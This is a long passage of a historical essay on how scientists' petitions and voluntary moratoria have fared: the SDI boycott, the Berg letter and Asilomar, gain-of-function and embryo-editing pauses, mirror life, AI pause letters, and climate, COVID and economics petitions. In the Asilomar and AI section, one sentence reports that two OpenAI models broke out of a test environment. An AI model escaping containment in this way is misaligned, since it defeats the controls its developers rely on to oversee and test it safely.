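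The pledge is more likely to have affected the 1987 budget. If Congress had granted the same share of Reagan's request as in the previous year, SDI would have received about $3.6 billion, or $0.4 billion more than it did. The pledge may account for part of this difference. But Reagan had also asked for 30 per cent more than he had the year before, and Congress had just passed a law to reduce the deficit. Aides to three Democratic senators had interviewed more than 75 people involved in SDI and found nothing to justify official claims of "incredible" progress. Any of these could have led legislators to cut the request even if they had never heard of the pledge.

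For 1988, legislators also had a detailed technical study of lasers and particle beams from the American Physical Society. Gwynne reports in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that the study questioned several of the programme's fundamental assumptions. Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, linked expert studies like this with SDI's declining credibility in Congress. Unlike a list of physicists who refuse to build a laser, a study explaining why the laser isn't powerful enough gives legislators an argument to use against the programme's managers.

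SDI's actual budget still rose every year from 1985 to 1990. The boycott didn't deprive it of researchers either. An SDI official said that very little of the work was basic research, and that only a small percentage of technical and engineering specialists had signed. Even at Cornell, an engineer used SDI money to study semiconductor crystals, as Charles describes in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*. Sweet observed that the military was funding a growing share of physics research while the number of signatures rose.

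The signatories' more modest achievement was that, after 1985, officials could no longer plausibly cite academics' interest in grants as evidence that scientists supported SDI. Slayton's *Discursive Choices* treats the boycott as a social movement in which scientists also challenged how universities worked with the military. By that measure, it was more successful than its effect on the budget suggests. Cornell, for example, required researchers applying for SDI money to state in writing that the university did not permit classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity.

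### Conditions for success

The scientists came closest to getting what they wanted in 1946, when Congress was still deciding between rival bills and they could argue in public. In July 1945 they couldn't take their case to voters, and no official with the power to stop the bombing wanted to. The Franck Report failed under those conditions, even though it contained a specific proposal from eminent scientists and reached Stimson's department before the bomb was ready.

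McMahon was willing to sponsor the scientists' cause in 1946, and Kennedy wanted a test ban partly because of his relations with Moscow. Opponents of SDI also had allies in the Senate, but too few to end the programme. Such allies make a statement's influence harder to measure, because they might have acted without it, but they may also be necessary for it to have any influence. A senator who already wants to cut a programme can quote the physicists who oppose it, while an official who wants to protect it will look for physicists who support it.

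Scientists also did more than collect signatures before the successful decisions. They lobbied Congress for months in 1945 and 1946, and they met with their Soviet counterparts for years before the test ban. But signatories' personal risk doesn't seem to predict success. Szilard's junior colleagues risked their careers and changed nothing, while some who campaigned for the McMahon Act risked much less. These patterns come from only four famous episodes, so none of them is a reliable rule.

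The scientists did not need to agree among themselves either. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence initially backed the losing bill in 1945. Teller, by then one of the country's best-known weapons physicists, testified against the test ban treaty in 1963, but the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

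## Biologists' calls to halt research in their own field

In 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues to put off certain genetic experiments and promised to put off their own. Their promise removed one reason for refusing, because a researcher who waited wouldn't lose the race to the signatories. The biologists were in a stronger position than the physicists who signed Szilard's petition, who had helped to build the atomic bomb but couldn't stop anyone from dropping it. Most signatories of the 2023 pause letter, unlike the biologists, were asking companies they didn't work for to stop.

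### Recombinant DNA, 1973–1976

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different sources. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg combined bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, might pick up tumour genes and infect laboratory staff. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he put the experiments on hold, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

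In June 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire heard about a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. A majority voted to tell the national academies of science and medicine that they were concerned. The conference chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote that some of the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if necessary, but did not ask for a halt to the research.

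The National Academy of Sciences consulted Berg, whose committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In this statement, which became known as the Berg letter, the committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For other animal DNA, the committee asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully.

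The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the deferral to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They asked for an international meeting early the next year to discuss both, and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee. Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had carried out the first gene-cloning experiments and so had a lot to lose from a delay.

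Berg and Singer (1995) recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that many scientists were dismayed but everyone observed the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's history gives the same account. The evidence for perfect compliance is weaker than it sounds, because nobody was inspecting laboratories and Berg and Singer had helped to organise the effort. But there is no well-known case of a researcher defying the request.

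NIH created the advisory committee on 7 October 1974, less than three months after the letter appeared. The committee's official duties repeated the signatories' request almost word for word, including "devising guidelines to be followed by investigators working with potentially hazardous" molecules. Evidence of a petition's influence is rarely this direct. The signatories had the advantage of writing on behalf of a national academy and asking for something one agency could do by itself.

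The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 people attended, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an AI safety institute, describes how a law professor frightened many participants on the last night by explaining who might be liable if someone got hurt. The organisers hadn't planned a vote because they expected no consensus. Participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly approved the recommendations. James Watson and Cohen voted against them, although both had signed the Berg letter.

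The participants agreed that most of the research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The table simplifies the scheme in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975).

| Risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
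| Low | Restricted access; no pipetting by mouth | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria |
| High | Airlocks, showers, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Extending the drug resistance of a highly virulent human pathogen |
| Too high for now | None adequate, so defer the experiment | Cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or toxin genes |

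The weakened bacteria helped to end the moratorium because scientists could resume work without first agreeing on how dangerous a new organism would be. They could make the organism from a strain that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

The NIH committee met just after the conference and recommended using the Asilomar rules for the time being. When it proposed more detailed guidelines that summer, many critics wrote in, most to complain that the draft was too lax. The committee then voted item by item on three competing versions, and NIH issued the final guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines required some experiments to use a strain of *E. coli* of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Grace notes that the strains turned out to be hardier than their designers believed.

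The feared organisms never appeared. Berg and Singer wrote that "literally millions" of experiments over twenty years had produced no documented hazard to public health, and NIH relaxed the rules until most of this research was unregulated. Grace found no strong evidence on whether scientists in 1975 should have known that the risk was so low. The episode shows that researchers can organise a pause, but it does not show that a pause would protect anyone from a real danger.

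### Why the moratorium held

Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that the field's small size made a voluntary consensus easier, and that commercial pressure and fiercer competition would make one harder today. The signatories also asked for little. They kept the list of experiments short, partly so that other scientists would accept it, and only seven months passed between the letter and the meeting, so a researcher could do other work in the meantime without losing a career.

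Public funding mattered more for the guidelines than for the moratorium. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold money from anyone who broke its rules. In 1974 it had no such rules, so the moratorium depended on persuasion. Still, a biologist who relied on NIH grants had reason not to defy a request the agency was about to take up.

Commercial interest was small in 1974. Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had applied for a patent on the technique, but few people knew this at the time of the conference, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). Cobb notes in *Money and murder* (2025) that company representatives also took part. But nobody was selling a product yet, so a delay of a few months cost companies little. Private firms later followed the NIH guidelines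 although they didn't have to. Berg believes that the prospect of commercial products eventually made people lose interest in banning the research.

Many scientists also hoped to avoid legislation by regulating themselves, because laws would be harder to change once the science improved. Federal, state and local legislators proposed controls during the 1970s, but none of the proposals that the National Library of Medicine describes became law. However, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some of the research and set up a review board of mostly non-scientists.

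### Who was in the room

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study science and democracy, develop this criticism in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They argue that the scientists who wrote the rules stood to gain most from permissive ones. Most of these scientists came from the United States, some from Europe and none from the developing world. The organisers left ethics and biological weapons off the agenda and reduced the remaining issues to how to keep organisms inside a laboratory, a problem that molecular biologists understood.

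Jasanoff and her co-authors argue that this choice had consequences. The participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess its risks. When companies began selling genetically modified crops, farmers, ecologists and consumers in many countries fought over their release, as well as over patents and control of the food supply. A longer agenda in 1975 probably would not have prevented these conflicts, but the scientists' agreement on containment did nothing to settle them.

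Berg and Singer replied that the omission was deliberate, because the meeting had little time and most applications of genetic engineering were still speculative. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, thought the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. Attendees who returned to Asilomar 25 years later reached the same conclusion, according to a participant's account in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015).

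Both sides could be right. Scientists agreed on airlocks and weakened bacteria in a few days, but they could not have agreed that quickly on whether anyone should redesign plants or people. The critics' objection is strongest where scientists treat agreement on safety measures as permission to ignore the ethical question.

The participants were biased even about safety. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think other people's experiments were risky and their own were safe. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own work.

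### Making pathogens more dangerous

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them. After two groups made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, influenza researchers voluntarily stopped such work in 2012. According to a timeline by the Third World Network, an advocacy group, they ended the halt themselves a year later. Like Berg's colleagues, they were able to stop their own work, which also meant they could decide when to resume it.

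On 14 July 2014 a different group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group (2014), said researchers should curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of their risks and benefits. Its statement had 18 original signatories and cited Asilomar as a possible model. Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, the two scientists best known for such experiments, did not sign it. They joined a rival group, Scientists for Science, whose 36 founding signatories said about two weeks later that researchers could do this work safely.

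CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* describes the rival statement, which included a reasonable objection to the comparison with 1975. Recombinant DNA had been almost unregulated then, whereas strict rules already covered dangerous pathogens. The group wanted safer laboratories and better-trained staff rather than limits on types of experiment. It also suggested that a neutral body, such as the National Academy of Sciences, hold a meeting on the subject.

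Michael Imperiale signed both camps' statements. In a comment in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), he and a co-author, who had also signed the Cambridge statement, explained that they shared the concern about safety and wanted a discussion, but had never supported a moratorium. Others read the Cambridge statement as a call for a halt, and its word "curtailed" was vague enough to allow either reading.

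On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while it assessed the risks and benefits. The Cambridge group had asked for much the same thing three months earlier. But NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* cites a series of accidents at government laboratories as the reason. The same accidents had prompted the Cambridge statement, which opens with them. The accidents might have led to a pause without any statement, but the scientists may have helped turn general alarm about laboratories into a review of one kind of experiment.

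The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and reviewed proposals case by case. On 28 July 2026 it banned federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, as NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced. The ban followed a pandemic and a bitter dispute over whether it began in a laboratory, so the 2014 signatories can't claim much credit for the policy. Scientists had voted for the recommendations that led to the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines, but officials imposed this ban, more than 13 years after influenza researchers ended their own voluntary halt.

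### Editing human embryos

CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for changing DNA, made it realistic to edit an embryo in ways that later generations would inherit. In 2015 one of its developers, Jennifer Doudna, held a meeting in Napa, California, that she modeled on Asilomar, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. That March a group that included Berg and Baltimore called on scientists worldwide to hold off on making heritable changes to the human genome.

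In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The 2015 appeal had not stopped him. It may have discouraged others, but nobody knows how many would otherwise have tried.

In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 colleagues, including Berg and two CRISPR pioneers, published another call for a moratorium in *Nature*. This time they asked governments to commit to allowing no heritable editing in patients for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each country could then decide for itself, after public notice and debate. Many countries already prohibited the procedure, but governments did not agree to the global moratorium.

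He Jiankui's experiment exposed a weakness of voluntary restraint. In 1974, a biologist who ignored the call to pause would have gained a few months' lead and angered the people who reviewed his grant applications. A scientist who edited embryos could hope to become famous for doing it first, and didn't need American public money. The disagreement over whether to edit embryos was also largely about values, and Berg and Baltimore themselves thought a meeting like Asilomar was a poor way to settle such disputes.

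### Mirror life

The molecules of life have a handedness. Natural proteins, for example, are made of "left-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have molecules of the opposite handedness, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause disease in people, animals and plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes their article and technical report as a call for a moratorium, and adds that some scientists think mirror life is more than ten years away.

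The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of the authors had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that they don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria. Like the signatories of the Berg letter, they gave up a goal of their own. They also acted before companies had products to defend.

The warning has since gained institutional support. A conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 discussed the hazards and how to govern the research, and further meetings followed. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund such work, according to ECOticias. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed beginning with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could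 lead to stronger government action. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford et al., 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, advised that work on laws and treaties, which take a long time, should start at the same time as quicker measures.

Scientists still disagree about how much related research to restrict. Mirror-image proteins last longer in the body than natural ones and could make good drugs, so a chemist with no interest in mirror bacteria may want to make them. But each advance in making them also brings scientists closer to building a mirror cell. In March 2026, according to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built some of its parts.

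The call to halt mirror life research has won agreement, but it has not yet had to stop anyone who badly wanted to continue. A meeting at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference suggests that agreement is harder to reach in fields where many people already have jobs. Participants produced 27 short appeals, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. In *Spineless again*, the campaign group Biosafety Now complained that participants agreed about the threat from mirror life but reached no consensus on AI or on research with dangerous pathogens, the two fields where many people already worked.

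### Asilomar and AI

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute deliberately followed the biologists' example by holding an AI conference at Asilomar. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* calls the choice of venue "no coincidence". The participants, mostly AI researchers with some economists, lawyers and philosophers, discussed and voted on a list of proposals. The 23 proposals supported by at least 90 per cent of participants became the Asilomar AI Principles, which the institute opened for signature.

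The principles resemble the 1975 recommendations in name and format more than in content. One of them says that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves must be subject to strict safety and control measures, but it doesn't specify the measures. The 1975 recommendations matched types of experiment to precautions such as gloves or an airlock. The AI researchers also had no moratorium to end, and no funder made their principles a condition for grants. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) draw on the history of biotechnology to criticise the principles, and count them among many "industry-driven" attempts to address the social risks of AI.

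In 2015, Grace, who later led the AI Impacts surveys, compared AI safety with recombinant DNA. Both involved new and speculative risks, and in both a single mistake might be too damaging to learn from. But the biologists were dealing with experiments they could do immediately, and some of the most eminent people in the field led the effort. AI researchers in 2015 were mostly preparing for dangers at least fifteen years away, and few leading figures were involved. Both differences have since shrunk. Turing Award winners now sign warnings about AI, and staff at AI companies say models already do part of their research.

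Frontier AI also has few leading laboratories, so a halt might need the agreement of fewer organisations than in 1974. But the scientists in those laboratories have less control over the work than the biologists did. Berg could postpone his own experiment, whereas if an engineer at Google refused to train a model, the company would probably give the job to someone else. The chief executives who signed the extinction statement had the power to stop their companies' work, but they did not promise to do so.

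The other conditions are mostly missing for AI. Private companies pay for frontier AI, so no public agency can enforce guidelines by withholding grants as NIH did. Commercial interest is enormous, and companies in the United States and China are competing with each other. A law could replace the funder's power, but a legislature would have to pass it over the objections of some of those companies. NIH only had to change the terms of its own grants.

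AI researchers have also struggled to keep the question narrow. Rogers (2023) compared the Berg letter with the pause letter and noticed that in both cases a fairly specific concern quickly became a public proxy for wider ones. The biologists put most of those wider concerns aside at Asilomar. That would be hard to do with AI, because millions of people already use it and worry about their jobs, their children or their privacy as well as about losing control.

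The pause letter did set a six-month limit, and its signatories wanted laboratories to use that time to develop shared safety protocols. The biologists had a better idea of what such protocols would contain, because microbiologists had handled deadly germs for decades and researchers could test whether a weakened strain survived outside its dish. AI developers have no comparable standard for deciding whether a model is safely contained, and two of OpenAI's models have already broken out of a test environment.

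## Large petitions and opposing petitions in climate, public health and economics

Climate scientists have to persuade governments and voters to stop carbon emissions, whereas the biologists of 1974 could act on their concerns by putting off their own experiments. Epidemiologists and economists also have to persuade governments and voters. All three groups have tried to do this with petitions signed by many people, and their opponents have sometimes responded with petitions of their own.

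### Two warnings to humanity

In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *1992 World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, about 1,700 scientists, including most Nobel laureates in the sciences, called for an end to environmental destruction. Peace Magazine's *World scientists' warning to humanity* complained that the media had virtually ignored the warning.

*World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2017) was a second warning, signed by 15,364 people from 184 countries, nine times as many as had signed the first in 1992. It reported that carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 62 per cent since then and that most of the other trends had also worsened. The exception was the ozone layer, which had stabilised. The first warning can't be credited with that, because governments had agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals responsible. They had also signed the main United Nations climate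 treaty in June 1992, five months before the first warning.

Emissions might have risen faster without the 1992 warning, so their rise doesn't prove that it had no effect. But its signatories asked for so much, from cleaner energy to slower population growth and equality for women, that no minister could have granted more than a fraction of it. The Union of Concerned Scientists itself now calls parts of the text "deeply problematic", mainly because the warning focused on population and barely mentioned consumption by the rich.

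### The Oregon Petition

In 1998 the chemist Arthur Robinson mailed a petition to thousands of American scientists. It urged the government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, a new treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions, and denied that there was convincing evidence of catastrophic warming. The Oregon Petition, as it became known, drew about as many signatures as the pause letter on AI. It had 31,487 by 2016, according to Snopes' *Over 30,000 Scientists Declare Climate Change a Hoax?*.

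Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a suitable science could sign. About 9,000 signatories had a PhD and nearly 13,000 had only a bachelor's degree, and the list included doctors and vets. About 12 per cent had studied earth, environmental or atmospheric science. The organisers listed 39 people under climatology.

*Jokers Add Fake Names To Warming Petition* (The Seattle Times, 1998) reported that Robinson admitted he had made little attempt to check credentials. One signatory, supposedly a microbiologist in Boston, was "Dr. Geri Halliwell", the name of one of the Spice Girls. False entries were embarrassing but probably not numerous. Robinson later said that about 1,000 of some 32,000 names were under inquiry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Spicing up the global warming debate again*. Removing all of them would have left about 31,000 names, most of them belonging to people with no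 expertise in climate.

The petition also used the prestige of the National Academy of Sciences. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former Academy president who had defended the Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s, wrote the covering letter. The enclosed article imitated the layout of the Academy's journal. The Academy's council announced that it had nothing to do with the petition.

In 2001 the magazine Scientific American tried to contact a random sample of 30 of the 1,400 signatories who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science, and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only three of these had relevant expertise. Six would no longer sign, three didn't remember the petition, one had died and five didn't reply. The magazine roughly extrapolated that about 200 climate researchers supported the petition. An estimate based on three people could easily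 be far off, but it suggests that the petition had some qualified supporters and that they were a small part of the list.

Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt* puts the signatories at 0.3 per cent of the 10.6 million Americans who had earned a qualifying degree since 1970–71. This is a fair reply to the claim that scientists in general reject the evidence for warming. It does not show that the other 99.7 per cent accept it, because most of them never received the petition.

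Critics used the petition as an example of how to mislead people with numbers, but within weeks politicians who opposed the Kyoto Protocol were citing it at congressional hearings and on the Senate floor. The petition can't be why the United States stayed out of the treaty, because in July 1997 the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. It did give senators a scientific argument for that position.

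An American science education group parodied a similar list, of scientists who doubted evolution. Its own list, Project Steve, accepts only scientists who support evolution and are named Steve, Stephanie or a variant. About 1 per cent of Americans have such a name, so each signature represents roughly a hundred potential ones. The organisers said they didn't want anyone to think that the longer list decides a scientific question.

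### Counting papers instead of people

Researchers who wanted a better measure of agreement on climate change had trouble getting scientists to answer surveys. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, called the response rates "pitiful" and added that "consensus" could mean accepting the basic physics, accepting every word of an official report or supporting a particular policy. Many researchers therefore turned to scientists' publications.

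William Anderegg and colleagues took lists of people who had signed public statements on either side and looked up what each had published. Scientific American reports that researchers unconvinced by the evidence made up 2.5 per cent of the 200 who had published most on climate. The unconvinced researchers had published an average of 89 papers each, compared with 408 for the others. Publication counts are an imperfect measure of expertise, since journal reviewers may be harder on unpopular views, but they are hard for a non-expert to fake.

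John Cook and colleagues published the best-known count in 2013. Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* explains that Cook, the founder of Skeptical Science, wanted to close the gap between what scientists think and what the public believes they think. Volunteers from his website rated the abstracts of 11,944 scientific papers from 1991 to 2011. Nearly every abstract had at least two raters, who did not see the authors' names.

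| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those taking a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses it, openly or by implication | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Rejects it | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Says the cause is uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Takes no position | 7,930 | 66.4% | – |

The 97 per cent figure, which psychologists later used in experiments on consensus messages, therefore describes a third of the abstracts. Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own papers. Only 14 per cent of those contacted replied, but they judged that 97.2 per cent of their papers that took a position endorsed human-caused warming. They also judged that more than half of the papers whose abstracts had seemed silent or undecided endorsed it.

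The main objection is that most of the papers were not about what causes warming. Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, gives the example of a paper on carbon taxes. Its author is a tax expert who takes the climate science on trust, so the paper adds no evidence about the climate. Tol, an economist, also suspected that people who doubt human-caused warming seldom choose to study its effects or how to prevent it. He found that among papers on research methods and past climates, which are closer to the question of what causes warming, about 93 per cent of those that took a position endorsed human-caused warming.

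Tol thought that agreement could be as low as 90 or 91 per cent after allowing for rating errors. Cook's team answered in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2014) that a mistake in this calculation had created about 300 rejections that didn't exist, nearly four times as many as the volunteers had found. The reply doesn't refute Tol's point about relevance, but that point makes little difference to the conclusion. Tol had "no doubt" that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming.

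Powell (2019) objected from the other side, arguing that Cook should not have excluded papers that express no position. Geologists rarely state that they accept continental drift, and climate scientists may likewise see no need to restate what everyone in their field accepts. *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021) includes papers that take no position. It reports four sceptical papers in a random sample of 3,000 published since 2012, and puts the consensus above 99 per cent. This probably overstates active agreement, because a paper that never mentions the cause of warming still counts towards the consensus. But the dispute is now over whether the figure is 99 per cent or somewhere lower in the 90s, and both sides can try to settle it by checking the same papers, which is not possible for the Oregon Petition.

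### Standing assessments

A government can learn from a count of papers that scientists agree, but not how fast seas will rise or how sure scientists are. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to provide that information. Its authors review the published research and state how confident they are in each finding. They have to respond to comments on their drafts from other experts and governments. Government representatives then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

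The approval makes the summary harder to ignore, because a minister who calls it alarmist is disputing a text that their own government accepted. Skeptical Science describes how sceptics compare the Oregon Petition's 30,000 names with the roughly 2,000 scientists who wrote or reviewed the IPCC's volume on physical science. But when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the IPCC for a special report on warming of 1.5°C, and no government has asked Robinson for anything comparable.

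Line-by-line approval takes years, and oil-exporting countries can use it to press for weaker wording. The IPCC also doesn't recommend policies, so governments can accept its findings and still do little, as many have. The International AI Safety Report doesn't need governments to approve each sentence, so it can come out faster, but governments can more easily disown its conclusions.

### Two declarations on COVID-19

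On 4 October 2020, three epidemiologists and health researchers, Martin Kulldorff, Sunetra Gupta and Jay Bhattacharya, released the Great Barrington Declaration. They proposed "focused protection", in which people at low risk from COVID-19 would resume normal life and build up immunity through infection while society shielded the old and the sick. Common Dreams (2020) reports that they launched it at a libertarian think tank in Massachusetts and that Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health, called its supporters "a fringe component of epidemiology".

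Later that month another group of researchers published the John Snow Memorandum in the medical journal *The Lancet*. They argued that no country could keep the virus away from vulnerable people while it spread freely among everyone else, and that governments should suppress it until vaccines arrived.

Each side could now point to thousands of scientists. According to the declaration's website, more than 9,500 medical and public health scientists signed it within ten days, but most of the names were hidden from the public, and reporters found a "Dr. Johnny Bananas" on the list (NY1, 2020). The general public could also sign the declaration, which eventually passed 900,000 signatures. The memorandum was for scientists and health professionals and received about 7,000. Neither total shows what most epidemiologists thought, because neither group had surveyed a defined population.

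The scientists who wrote the declaration at first got a better hearing than their opponents did. On 5 October, the day after its release, they met Alex Azar, the US health secretary, and Scott Atlas, an adviser to President Trump. Azar wrote afterwards that they had given "strong reinforcement" to the administration's strategy, according to The Day's *Proposal to hasten herd immunity grabs White House attention, appalls top scientists*. A week later, two White House officials cited the declaration in a call with journalists, according to Talking Points Memo's *White House Embraces ‘Herd Immunity’ Declaration That Encourages COVID-19 Infections* (2020).

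The meeting took place one day after the declaration appeared, so the signatures can't have been the reason for it. Officials were also already sympathetic, and the declaration mostly gave them a document to cite. A report by Democrats on the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis describes a senior health adviser pushing for a herd immunity strategy in July and quotes testimony that Atlas had been influential even earlier. Florida's governor held a public discussion with Kulldorff and Bhattacharya in late September and lifted most restrictions on businesses the next day.

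The scientists' later careers fit this explanation. Rochelle Walensky, who had co-written the memorandum, ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention under President Biden. In 2025, during Trump's second term, Bhattacharya took Collins's former job as director of the National Institutes of Health. Each side gained influence when a president who agreed with it took office, and the number of signatories had little effect.

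John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the quality of research, set out to test the common view that the declaration represented a minority of experts (Ioannidis, 2022). He found that 20 of the declaration's 47 leading signatories and 11 of the memorandum's 34 were among the most cited scientists in their fields, based on citations over their whole careers. He also found that the memorandum's leading signatories had far more Twitter followers, and suggested that this had made their view look more dominant than it was.

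The difference in citations, 43 per cent against 32, is small enough to be due to chance. Even a large difference would not have answered his question, because the organisers chose these people, and their fame does not show what the rest of their profession believed. A much-cited chemist may also know little about epidemics.

Critics concentrated on Ioannidis's use of the "Kardashian index", which compares a scientist's Twitter following with their citations. Orac (2022), a medical blogger, objected that the index had always been a joke. *The Kardashian index* (Hall, 2014) does present it as a measure of inflated reputations, but a scientist who explains a pandemic to the public will naturally gain followers faster than citations. Ioannidis had made a stronger argument earlier. *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* (Ioannidis, 2020), published two days before the declaration,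 argued that the number of signatories should not decide what is scientifically true.

Journalists can make a letter's signatories look more expert than they are. In March 2020 more than 2,000 people signed an open letter asking Sweden's government for stricter measures, and foreign newspapers described them as doctors, scientists and professors. *Misinformation and de-contextualization* points out that none of the letter's six main authors worked in public health and that many signatories were still students.

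### Economists against governments

In May 1930, 1,028 American economists asked Congress to reject the Smoot–Hawley bill, which raised tariffs on thousands of imports, and President Hoover to veto it if it passed. They predicted that prices would rise, that other countries would retaliate and that American exporters would suffer. Hoover signed the bill in June.

The economists petitioned late, after both houses had passed versions of the tariff bill. But the final Senate vote was 44 to 42, so one senator switching sides would have produced a tie. Most senators had little reason to switch. A senator who wanted protection for local sugar growers could get it by voting for a shoe tariff that another state's senators wanted. The gains went to producers who followed the bill closely, while the costs were spread thinly over millions of shoppers who didn't.

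Canada and several European countries retaliated, as the economists had warned. The volume of American imports fell by about 40 per cent in two years, although the economic historian Douglas Irwin attributes only about a quarter of this to higher tariffs, including the extra tariff burden caused by falling prices. The Depression accounts for much of the rest. In 1934, after voters had replaced the president and the majority in Congress, legislators let the new president negotiate lower tariffs. The election and the collapse of trade probably did more to change the policy than the economists' petition.

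The 364 economists who attacked the British government's budget in March 1981 have a poor reputation. The chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, had raised taxes in a recession to reduce borrowing and inflation. The economists wrote that neither theory nor evidence gave reason to expect such policies to control inflation permanently, and that the policies would "deepen the depression". Margaret Thatcher's government kept to the budget. Output began to grow again within months, and inflation fell from about 12 per cent in 1981 to about 5 per cent in 1983.

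Thatcher's supporters have cited this ever since as proof that hundreds of experts can all be wrong. The economists' defenders reply that unemployment kept rising until the mid-1980s and that the recovery would have been faster without the tax rises. The government also cut interest rates with the budget, which helped growth. Events soon contradicted the economists if "depression" meant falling output, but they were largely right if it meant mass unemployment. They had given no figures or dates that could settle the matter. They also said there were alternative policies but named none, which made the letter easier to sign and easier for the government to dismiss.

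In January 2019 American economists made a much more specific request, calling for a tax on carbon emissions that would rise every year, with equal rebates to all citizens and a charge on imports from countries without a similar policy. More than 3,500 signed, including 28 Nobel laureates (counting later signatories), every living former chair of the Federal Reserve and former White House advisers from both parties. A 2011 University of Chicago survey of its standing panel of prominent economists had provided independent evidence of agreement, with about nine in ten saying that a carbon tax was a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-efficiency rules for cars.

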